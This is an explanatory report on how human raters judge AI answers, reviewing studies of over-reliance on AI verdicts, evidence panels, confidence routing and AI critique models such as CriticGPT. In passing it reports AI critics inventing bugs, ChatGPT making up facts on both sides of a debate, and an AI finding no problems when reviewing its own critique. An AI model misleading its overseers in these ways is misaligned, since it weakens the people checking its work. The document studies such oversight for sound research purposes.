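Participants who had to type in corrections rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones. Their raw accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Once the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

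The paper's abstract is more negative, stating that the requirement "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". The claim about incorrect suggestions is correct, but the abstract leaves out the drop in false rejections and the unchanged accuracy. "Engagement" here means the number of corrections, which does not measure attention. The results look more like a change of criterion than a loss of sensitivity.

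Participants may have accepted doubtful figures to avoid the extra typing. The requirement could also have made them check their suspicions. Someone who wrongly suspected a figure would look for the right one, find the same number in the table and withdraw the objection. If the figure was in fact wrong but the participant could not find a replacement, they might give up and accept it. Both explanations predict fewer rejections of both correct and incorrect figures, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

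The first three figures had no clear effect on later judgements, although the researchers had expected early impressions of the AI to last. The small bonus made no difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited their performance.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical of them caught more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone quick to reject them.

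### A form in which both verdicts take the same work

If rejecting an answer takes more work than accepting it, raters will accept more answers. Survey researchers have long seen the same behaviour in respondents who learn that certain replies lead to follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the answers and another correct the rejected ones. The second group can also catch false rejections, because someone looking for the right answer may find that the rejected one was already correct.

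If only raters who accept an answer have to give an objection, rejecting becomes the quicker choice, which creates the opposite problem. It is fairer to require the same steps for either verdict and have each rater argue against their own first opinion. This could work as follows for answer A.

| Step | Rater who first thinks A is sound | Rater who first thinks A is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a provisional verdict | Sound | Flawed |
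| 2. Highlight the words that matter most | "the heat destroys the spores" | "the heat destroys the spores" |
| 3. Write the strongest reason why the verdict may be wrong | "Pasteurising may not be hot enough" | "The heat may be enough after all" |
| 4. Search for a source and paste the sentence that settles the point | A sentence from a health agency | A sentence from a health agency |
| 5. Choose the final verdict | Flawed | Flawed |

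Each rater highlights one phrase, writes one sentence and does one search. Step 4 needs a "no reliable source found" option for both verdicts. Otherwise raters who cannot find a source may switch to whichever verdict seems easier to support.

This form is a proposal, and a designer would need to test it against a simpler one. It also takes longer to complete. If nine in ten answers are sound, raters spend most of the extra time confirming sound answers, so the form is best kept for questions where an error could do harm.

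The two verdicts may still take different amounts of work, because a rater can stop after spotting an obvious error but may feel obliged to keep looking after finding none. The designer can compare how long raters take to reach each verdict on test answers, then check whether the form has changed d′ or only c.

### Why quotas produce trivial faults

A quota also makes it harder to accept an answer, because every rater has to list flaws. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain one serious error each and the rest are sound. If the form requires three flaws per answer, raters will report 3,000 flaws, of which at least 2,900 will be trivial or invented.

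A rater could write that answer B is too short, cites no source and does not explain how to soothe the cough. These complaints are fair, but none is a reason to reject the answer. For answer A, a rater could meet the quota by writing that it is too long, repeats itself and cites no source, without checking the claim about spores. Raters who earn a fixed sum per answer have good reason to choose the faults that are easiest to find, and to stop at three.

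The resulting data would be hard to use. If the software counts flaws, answers A and B get the same result. If any flaw is enough to reject an answer, raters reject everything. Training a model on such complaints would mainly teach it to avoid whatever raters find easy to criticise.

Requiring a set number of checks avoids this. Raters could pick the two claims that would do the most harm if false, look them up and record the result, with "no error found" accepted as a complete answer. Planted errors would show whether raters were really checking.

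Even a careful check can fail if the rater has nothing reliable to compare the claim with. Translation raters see the original text beside the translation, so the evidence for most errors is on the screen. But a rater of answer A may search for pasteurised honey, find a shop's page that calls it safe, and approve the answer in good faith.

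## Showing raters evidence without a verdict

The rater who trusted the shop's page checked the claim but found a poor source. An evidence panel shows raters passages from sources so they don't have to search for them. The AI model that finds the passages can also generate an explanation of them and a verdict on the claim, so the designer has to decide how much of its output to show.

### What a panel can contain

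In the invented panel below, an AI model checks the claim that pasteurised honey is fine for a baby and gets it wrong.

| Part of the panel | Example | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Links and snippets for "pasteurised honey baby" | Saves the rater a search | Useful pages get lost among irrelevant ones |
| Quotations | "Do not give honey to babies under 12 months" | Puts the deciding fact on the screen | A quotation can omit an important qualification |
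| Reasoning | "Pasteurising heats honey, and heat kills bacteria" | Connects the sources to the claim | One wrong step can sound convincing |
| Verdict | "Accurate" | Helps raters who cannot judge for themselves | Raters can adopt it without reading anything else |
| Confidence | "High (95%)" | Suggests when to check more carefully | Can make a wrong verdict more persuasive |

The methods in the lower rows leave less of the thinking to the rater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a person check the answer.

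Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested different combinations of these parts in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI assistant checked one sentence at a time:

1. Split the sentence into factual claims.
2. Search the web for passages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select the most relevant passages and quote them word for word.
4. Explain what the quotations show about each claim.
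5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

### Sending only doubtful sentences to people

The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority judgement became the gold label.

The assistant checked each sentence 50 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict among the rest. They used the share of outputs with that verdict as the assistant's confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 40 usable outputs, the confidence was 0.75. These verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences.

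In the first wave of the study, 475 online raters judged the sentences without the assistant and were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of the five or six raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain here means that several raters often misjudged the same sentence.

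Raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Routing by confidence therefore means accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the other sentences to raters. With a threshold of 0.62, combined accuracy was 89.3%, with about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone.

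The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. Routing also doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. Of the about 236 sentences the AI got wrong, about 125 were above the threshold, where no person would have checked them. Designers who use routing should therefore also send raters a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

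Routing works only if the AI is less accurate when its confidence is low and people do better than the AI on those items. It barely helped across the varied tasks Xu and colleagues tested. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight datasets. On average, the methods they tried for combining human and AI judgements improved little on the better of the two alone. Raters with AI assistance also corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

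### Which version of the panel helped

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups with an average of 72 raters each. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw a debate in which the AI argued both for and against the sentence's accuracy. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of the groups.

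| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

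The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row. For unassisted raters, the paper gives 69.3% in a caption and 67.3% in its appendix, but only 67.3% fits the results in the last two columns. The gain from quotations is therefore probably six points rather than four.

Quotations helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than those with no help. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit.

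Showing the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% for these sentences, did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence figure but no evidence also did reliably worse where the AI was wrong. Several on-screen warnings that the assistant could be wrong or misleading were not enough to prevent over-reliance either.

The evidence that verdicts can mislead is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. When the AI was wrong, raters did worse with reasoning and verdicts added, and a drop that large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations was less certain (p = 0.023), and it was the only significant gain among nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If no version of the panel had any effect, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong, assuming the comparisons were independent. Raters with quotations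 also did significantly better than those who saw a debate or only a verdict with its confidence, but not significantly better than the other groups.

Quotations may still help raters when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right page and misread it. A rater who sees a health agency's warning about honey can reject answer A, even if the AI concluded that pasteurised honey is safe. However, the researchers divided the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were sound, so their results do not show how raters respond to misleading quotations.

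In the debate condition, raters saw two complete sets of evidence, reasoning and verdicts. They were no more accurate than unassisted raters, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. The panel was twice as long as the next longest version, and some raters may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

Some other groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether more motivated raters benefit from a panel.

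### Practised raters gained less

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people shown search results and quotations, to combine by majority vote. They allowed raters from the earlier experiments to return. On the 280 sentences, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and majority verdicts were 84.5% accurate. Combining these majority verdicts with the AI's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set of sentences.

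This was the study's best result, two points above the 89.3% from routing with unassisted raters. But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while many of the raters who saw quotations had since gained experience with the task. Practice may explain part or all of the two-point difference.

The third wave tested four groups, averaging 471 raters each, during the same period, which made the comparison fairer. Individual raters without assistance scored 82.7% on the full set, compared with 75.1% in the first wave.

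| What raters saw | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Full set, majority verdicts combined with the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | No reliable difference | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | No reliable difference | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Routing still did better than the AI alone, which scored 87.7%, but quotations no longer improved the result. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, made individual raters reliably worse.

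Raters may have improved because they learned to find the pages that the panel would have shown them. Some had also practised on fact-checking tasks for other teams. But the better raters may have been more likely to return, and raters also worked more slowly. They completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third, perhaps partly because three of the four groups in the third wave had a panel to read. Whatever the reason, a panel that helps a new team may be of little use to the same team later, so the designer should keep comparing raters who see the panel with raters who do not.

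### Passages, explanations and both sides of the case

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar trade-off with ChatGPT in an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge whether 20 claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool people, using facts from Wikipedia.

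One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT received the same ten passages before writing its explanations and arguments.

| What people saw | ChatGPT verdict right | ChatGPT verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
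| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was about the same with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), and explanations took less than half as long to read. But the average doesn't show that people who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw nothing. People given either one would have done better by always accepting ChatGPT's verdicts, which were right 78% of the time.

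The figures for wrong verdicts are imprecise because each person saw only about four such claims. Even so, the gap between 54% with passages and 35% with explanations fits the later results from Google DeepMind.

Adding passages to the explanation did not reliably protect people from its mistakes, although they spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each claim and so were probably reading the passages. Raters may therefore not use the sources on the screen to correct a verdict shown beside them.

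Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. They often chose the side that sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT could make up facts for either side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated this in its argument for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against it. Without a source, people had to choose between two equally fluent statements.

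When people shown only an explanation overruled a wrong one, they most often did so because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). A better-written explanation would remove that clue without necessarily being more accurate.

These studies also suggest that showing raters a verdict is the best choice only within a narrow range of AI accuracy. In the figures from Jain and colleagues, raters do better with quotations than with reasoning and verdicts when the AI is right on fewer than about 74% of sentences. When it is right on more than about 76%, its verdicts alone are more accurate than individual raters with either panel. The two thresholds are about 70% and 73% in the figures from Si and colleagues.

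This calculation assumes that the AI's accuracy doesn't change how raters respond to right and wrong verdicts, which neither study tested. It also leaves out majority voting. Still, it shows why routing affects the choice of panel. Routing sends people the sentences on which the AI is often wrong, where a verdict does the most harm.

### Why a search button is not enough

A simpler measure would be to give raters a search button and let them find their own evidence. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a similar arrangement with 199 people. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions while seeing a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. They could click a button to open Google's search results or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

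Whether people searched depended mainly on the person rather than the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to visit them when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to accept wrong answers, but they did better when the chatbot was right.

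The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict their accuracy. People who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or search summaries, were more accurate overall. But a given person did no better on questions where they visited more AI sources than usual, so the sources may not have caused the higher accuracy.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that over-reliance persists even when people can search. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how many wrong answers the chatbot caused. A count of pages also does not show what people read or whether the pages were reliable. But the results show that when searching is optional, many raters do not search, including those most inclined to trust the AI.

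Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited were sources linked in the chatbot's answers. Many raters will not open a link, so a rating screen should display the relevant passage itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced over-reliance on incorrect answers, but adds that junk sources or broken links presumably would not help.

### Building the panel

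For a new team of raters, these results favour a panel with quotations and no verdict. For the claim about pasteurised honey, the screen could show:

- the parent's question and the whole of answer A, with the claim highlighted
- two or three short passages that bear directly on the claim, with the sentences around them
- the publisher and date of each passage, and a link to the page
- the choices "supported", "contradicted", "sources conflict" and "no reliable source found"

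The panel should not include a summary that reveals the AI's conclusion. Green ticks, red crosses or a heading such as "Evidence against this claim" would also amount to a verdict.

Even without showing a verdict, the AI influences raters by choosing which passages they read. A page might say that pasteurised honey is safe to eat, then add in the next sentence that babies should not have it. If the panel quotes only the first sentence, the quotation is accurate but wrongly suggests that honey is safe for babies. Jain and colleagues' software checked that quotations matched the search results word for word, which prevents invented quotations but not misleading omissions.

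Their panel also took its quotations from an output that agreed with the AI's most common verdict, so the selection was not neutral even though the verdict was hidden. To reduce this problem, the designer can search separately for evidence that supports the claim and evidence that contradicts it, then show the strongest relevant passages from both. But the panel should not reserve equal space for each side, because a shop's advertisement would then appear to carry as much weight as the advice of several health agencies.

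A search for pasteurised honey may return irrelevant pages, such as ones about shelf life or flavour. Raters can mistake these for support, as voters on *Search Arena* did with irrelevant citations. If the search finds nothing relevant, the panel should display a message saying so instead of showing irrelevant pages.

Missing evidence is harder to notice. In the ChatGPT experiment, the ten passages lacked at least one necessary sentence for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was 67.6% accurate on these claims and 80.4% accurate on the others, and people who saw passages or explanations also did worse when evidence was missing. A rater who finds nothing about spores in the panel may wrongly conclude that the claim about them is unimportant. The form should tell raters that the panel may be incomplete and let them search further, although searching can also mislead them. Yazan and colleagues cite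 five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

The designer can test for both problems by planting flawed evidence panels as well as wrong answers. One test item could pair a false claim with a quotation that omits the decisive qualification, and another with passages on an unrelated subject. If raters who see these panels accept the false claims more often than raters without a panel do, the panel needs more context or a better search.

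In Si and colleagues' experiment, people took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with an explanation. For 1,000 claims, that is about 42 hours versus 17. In the DeepMind study, every form of assistance slowed raters down, and search results alone took the longest. A few selected quotations are therefore a better use of raters' time than a long list of results. Routing saves more time, since a threshold of 0.62 would have sent people only 15% of the sentences.

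Raters can like the panel without judging answers any better, so its effect needs to be measured separately. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation in AI fact-checking tools with 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists. The explanations made the tools seem clearer and more useful, but did not consistently improve performance and sometimes led to overconfidence.

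Some questions have answers that change or depend on the wording, so no single source settles them. Yazan and colleagues asked which country had the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but an update to the sources soon afterwards put Guyana first. Another question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Estonia created a legal basis for access in 2000, but the researchers counted France's recognition in 2009 as the first because Estonia had not described access as a basic human right. A panel that quoted only a source on Estonia would make the wrong answer, 2000, look settled.

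Raters need a way to report such cases without guessing. Jain and colleagues used a form that included the options "unsupported", "disputed" and "can't confidently assess". But they counted the first two as "inaccurate" and the third as a mistake when calculating accuracy, so their results do not show whether a panel helps raters recognise an open question. In practice, an expert should review answers that raters mark "sources conflict" or "no reliable source found", and the designer should record the date of any gold label that could change.

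## Giving raters critiques written by an AI

A rater with the right passage on the screen still has to notice that it contradicts the answer. A critique points out the contradiction. For answer A, it might read: "The answer claims that the heat destroys the spores. Pasteurising does not destroy them, so this advice could give a baby botulism." Researchers call a model that writes critiques a critique model, or critic.

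Unlike the AI error marks on translations, a critique gives a reason for its objection. But it also takes a position, which a panel of quotations does not, so a mistaken critique can mislead raters much as a wrong verdict does.

### How a critic works

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early AI critic built at OpenAI. People wrote critiques pointing out flaws in summaries, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate these critiques. Other people then marked which of the model's critiques were valid and useful, and the model learned to predict those marks as a helpfulness score. It also learned to predict whether an answer had any flaws.

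A rater can use such a critic as follows:

1. The critic reads the question, the answer and any source text, and writes several alleged flaws.
2. Software removes duplicates and puts the critiques with the highest helpfulness scores first.
3. The rater accepts, edits or rejects each critique and adds any flaws that the critic missed.
4. The rater scores the answer.

When asked for a critique, this critic produced one even if the answer was perfect. A designer could use the critic's flaw predictions to hide critiques of answers that seem sound, but raters would soon learn to read an empty list as a verdict that the answer is probably fine. An empty list is also weak evidence that an answer is sound. On summaries, the critic's flaw predictions identified poor answers better than its critiques did, so it could sometimes detect a flaw that it couldn't explain.

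### Three outcomes to keep apart

Studies of critics measure how many flaws people find, whose critiques other people prefer, and how often the final verdict on the answer is correct. Only the last measure directly shows whether the ratings have improved. In the following invented case, a critic comments on both honey answers but misses the claim about spores.

| | Rater alone | Rater with the critic |
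|---|---|---|
| Flaws noted in answer A | Too long | Too long, repeats itself, cites no source, doesn't mention fluids |
| Flaws noted in answer B | Too short | Too short, cites no source, suggests no other remedy, doesn't say when to see a doctor |
| Critiques that a second person prefers | | These, because they are more thorough |
| Answer that the rater chooses | A | A |

The rater has found eight real flaws instead of two and has written critiques that a colleague prefers, but the verdict is still wrong. It could also stay wrong if the critic caught the error about spores but falsely reported an equally serious one in answer B, such as a claim that honey is safe from six months.

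### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They used three kinds of summary: those the model wrote, those people wrote honestly, and those in which the same people deliberately hid a flaw. Raters wrote as many critiques as they could, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model. Six raters saw each summary, each in a different one of the six conditions.

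Raters with the critic found about 50% more flaws in all three kinds of summary and took about the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but raters also found more major and critical ones. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they adopted.

Raters might accept false critiques, so more critiques are not necessarily better. The researchers therefore asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to check whether raters had found the hidden flaw and whether the raters' other critiques were valid.

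| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

This is good evidence that the critic helped people find real flaws. But invalid critiques also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because raters wrote more critiques and about the same share were wrong.

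The average final rating of the model's summaries also fell, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the share of summaries that raters criticised at all rose from 54% to 78%. The researchers had no gold labels for these ratings, so the lower scores may be more accurate or only stricter.

As with an on-screen warning, extra false rejections could cancel the benefit. If 100 of 1,000 answers were flawed and a critic helped raters catch 45 of them instead of 27, overall accuracy would be unchanged if raters also rejected 18 more (2%) of the 900 sound answers. The experiment did not measure how often raters rejected summaries known to be sound.

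Saunders and colleagues had first tried a more direct test. People chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers compared their choices with the joint judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the model's critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been chance. The researchers dropped the test because it needed far more ratings to give a clear result. *Self-critiquing models* therefore shows that raters found more flaws, but not whether their verdicts improved. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary on the paper, says that comparison with careful human judges is in some sense the clearest evaluation.

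The task may also have left little room for improvement. OpenAI acknowledged that people understand such summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. A critic could help more with answers that raters cannot check in that time.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later, another OpenAI team tested a critic on computer code, which is harder to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to score well on the reward model. Because the contractors knew of at least one bug, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. Without a known bug to check for, they often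 disagreed about which critique was better.

The researchers tested the critic on inserted bugs and on natural ones that earlier raters had caught in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot, but less typical of the mistakes that models make. The natural bugs were all ones that a person could find, since raters had already caught them.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

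People who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may explain part of the difference. When contractors wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help, others preferred these to critiques by unassisted contractors 60% of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, gives this 60% as a result for assisted reviewers, but the figure measures which critiques people preferred, not how often reviewers reached the right verdict.

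The critic also invented bugs, and did so more often than people. The longer its list of alleged problems, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and picking the one with the highest total of two parts:

total = predicted quality + bonus × number of highlighted passages

With a larger bonus, the software picks longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best ratings for training a model.

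### Why people removed false bugs but added few real ones

In one test, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already in the form. The critiques they submitted contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but were no more complete. The researchers recorded the edits and found that contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged but seldom added new ones, which may explain both results.

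real bugs reported = real bugs named by the critic − those the person deletes + those the person adds

Suppose the critic names four real bugs and two invented ones, and a contractor deletes one invented bug and adds nothing. The contractor has made the critique more accurate but hasn't found anything that the critic missed. To find more real bugs than the critic, contractors have to add more real ones than they delete by mistake.

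Contractors assisted by the AI critic found more bugs and wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone, but they also made more false and trivial complaints. They invented fewer bugs than the critic did on its own.

### When correct verdicts were the measure

McAleese and colleagues also measured the accuracy of final verdicts. They showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to identify the correct solution and could not run the code. The critic made no significant difference to their accuracy.

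This was a hard test. The researchers had generated many solutions to find problems that would challenge the contractors, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search for better critiques. A newer critic with more attempts might do better, but the result shows that a critic can find more bugs on one task and still fail to improve verdicts on another.

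In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one rater had called flawless. When it named a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters checked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they reported such a problem in 6% of cases.

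The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out. Nobody checked the new ratings against gold labels either. The test does suggest a low-effort use for a critic, which is to choose the accepted answers that most need a second look.

### Critiques also direct attention

A critic's list can influence where people look as well as what they accept. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews alone, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that named every planted issue and that the researchers falsely presented as automatic.

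| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Median share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers who started with GPT-4's review reported about four more issues per program, but no more of the planted ones. GPT-4 had already identified 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added few. They kept most of its comments, many of which were minor. In one program, GPT-4 missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of 16.

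Neither kind of starting review saved time. Developers had to read the comments and check them against the code, even when the review listed every planted issue.

With only 24 reviews per condition, the study cannot rule out a moderate effect. The reported standard error implies that GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. GPT-4 is also outdated, and a better model would name more of the issues. Still, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests current AI reviewers, cites the experiment as a caution against trusting their reviews too much.

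Its finding about attention depends less on the model. Developers who started with GPT-4's reviews mostly looked where GPT-4 had found something. Between them, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. Similarly, raters who all read the same critique of an answer are more likely to miss the same flaw, so a majority vote corrects fewer of their mistakes.

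*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a research paper on the basis of one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper cannot establish a pattern, and the narrower range does not show which ratings were more accurate. The same AI reviewed its own critique and found no problems, although it had found several in the human critiques. This is another reason not to let a model check its own work.

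### Assisted review of court cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) measured final verdicts against gold labels and found a clear improvement. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, a US court can grant the other side a default judgment, but it must first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles. For each of seven requirements, such as proof of the last payment date, it quotes the relevant passages from the case files, explains them, and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

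This is narrower than an open-ended critique because lawyers and court staff decided in advance what the assistant should check. It combines a rubric broken into parts, an evidence panel and an AI verdict.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Both groups used the same checklist and had up to ten minutes per case. Three people had independently checked every case, and their majority decision set the gold label.

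Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and took 25.9% less time on each. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. Most of the students' improvement therefore came from following an assistant that was more accurate than they were. The one-point difference between the assistant alone and the two together could be chance.

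The study also separates false acceptances from false rejections. In the table, "alone" means without the assistant.

| Type of defect | Defects | Defective cases rejected, alone | With the assistant | Sound cases accepted, alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs a corrected claim | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

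For the first and last types, students with the assistant made fewer errors of both kinds, so it did not simply make them stricter or more lenient. But there were few defects. The rise from 73% to 82% is one more correct rejection in 11, and the rise from 61% to 94% is six more in 18. The software also marked a requirement as satisfied if a student had not finished it within ten minutes. Unassisted students were slower, so they may have missed some defects for lack of time.

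### When gains outweigh losses

Worledge and colleagues counted how often assisted students followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted students had judged correctly. This happened for most of the requirements, but only in a few cases each. More often, the assisted students followed a correct recommendation where unassisted students had been wrong. As with verdicts in an evidence panel, the balance depends on how often the assistant is right:

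net gain = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, the gain is the rise in people's accuracy on those items, and the loss is the fall in their accuracy on the other items. An assistant that is right 93% of the time makes people less accurate overall only if the loss is more than about 13 times the gain (0.93 / 0.07). If it is right 60% of the time, it does so if the loss is more than 1.5 times the gain.

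This helps explain why AI verdicts did so much better here than in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters judged only the sentences the AI was least confident about. It also means a designer cannot apply the court result to items chosen because the critic is unsure about them.

The average loss can be small even if the assistant makes serious mistakes. If it often gets one unusual type of case wrong, the people in those cases bear most of the harm. The students also used it for only one afternoon or evening. Court staff who use it for months may check it less carefully, or learn where it fails. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

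*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar balance. Across 736 answers, physicians made nearly five times as many helpful changes as harmful ones after AI advice. Those who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right gave up their answer after wrong advice 35.4% of the time.

When the AI's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% against 92%). The answers with supporting citations may have differed in other ways too, so the citations may not explain the whole change. The court study had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it doesn't show whether citations improved the students' accuracy.

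AI assistance has also made verdicts worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with known errors against a document. When software retrieved the relevant passages, people did about as well as with the full document and worked faster. When a model explained whether the document supported the answer, they were also fast, but they relied too much on the explanation and were less accurate. Long answers could make the problem worse. Rating chatbot answers is more like this task than like court review.

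### Critics in a laboratory's own work

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its work with raters. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a later report from the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. CriticGPT's successor can search a whole software project and run code. It automatically reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

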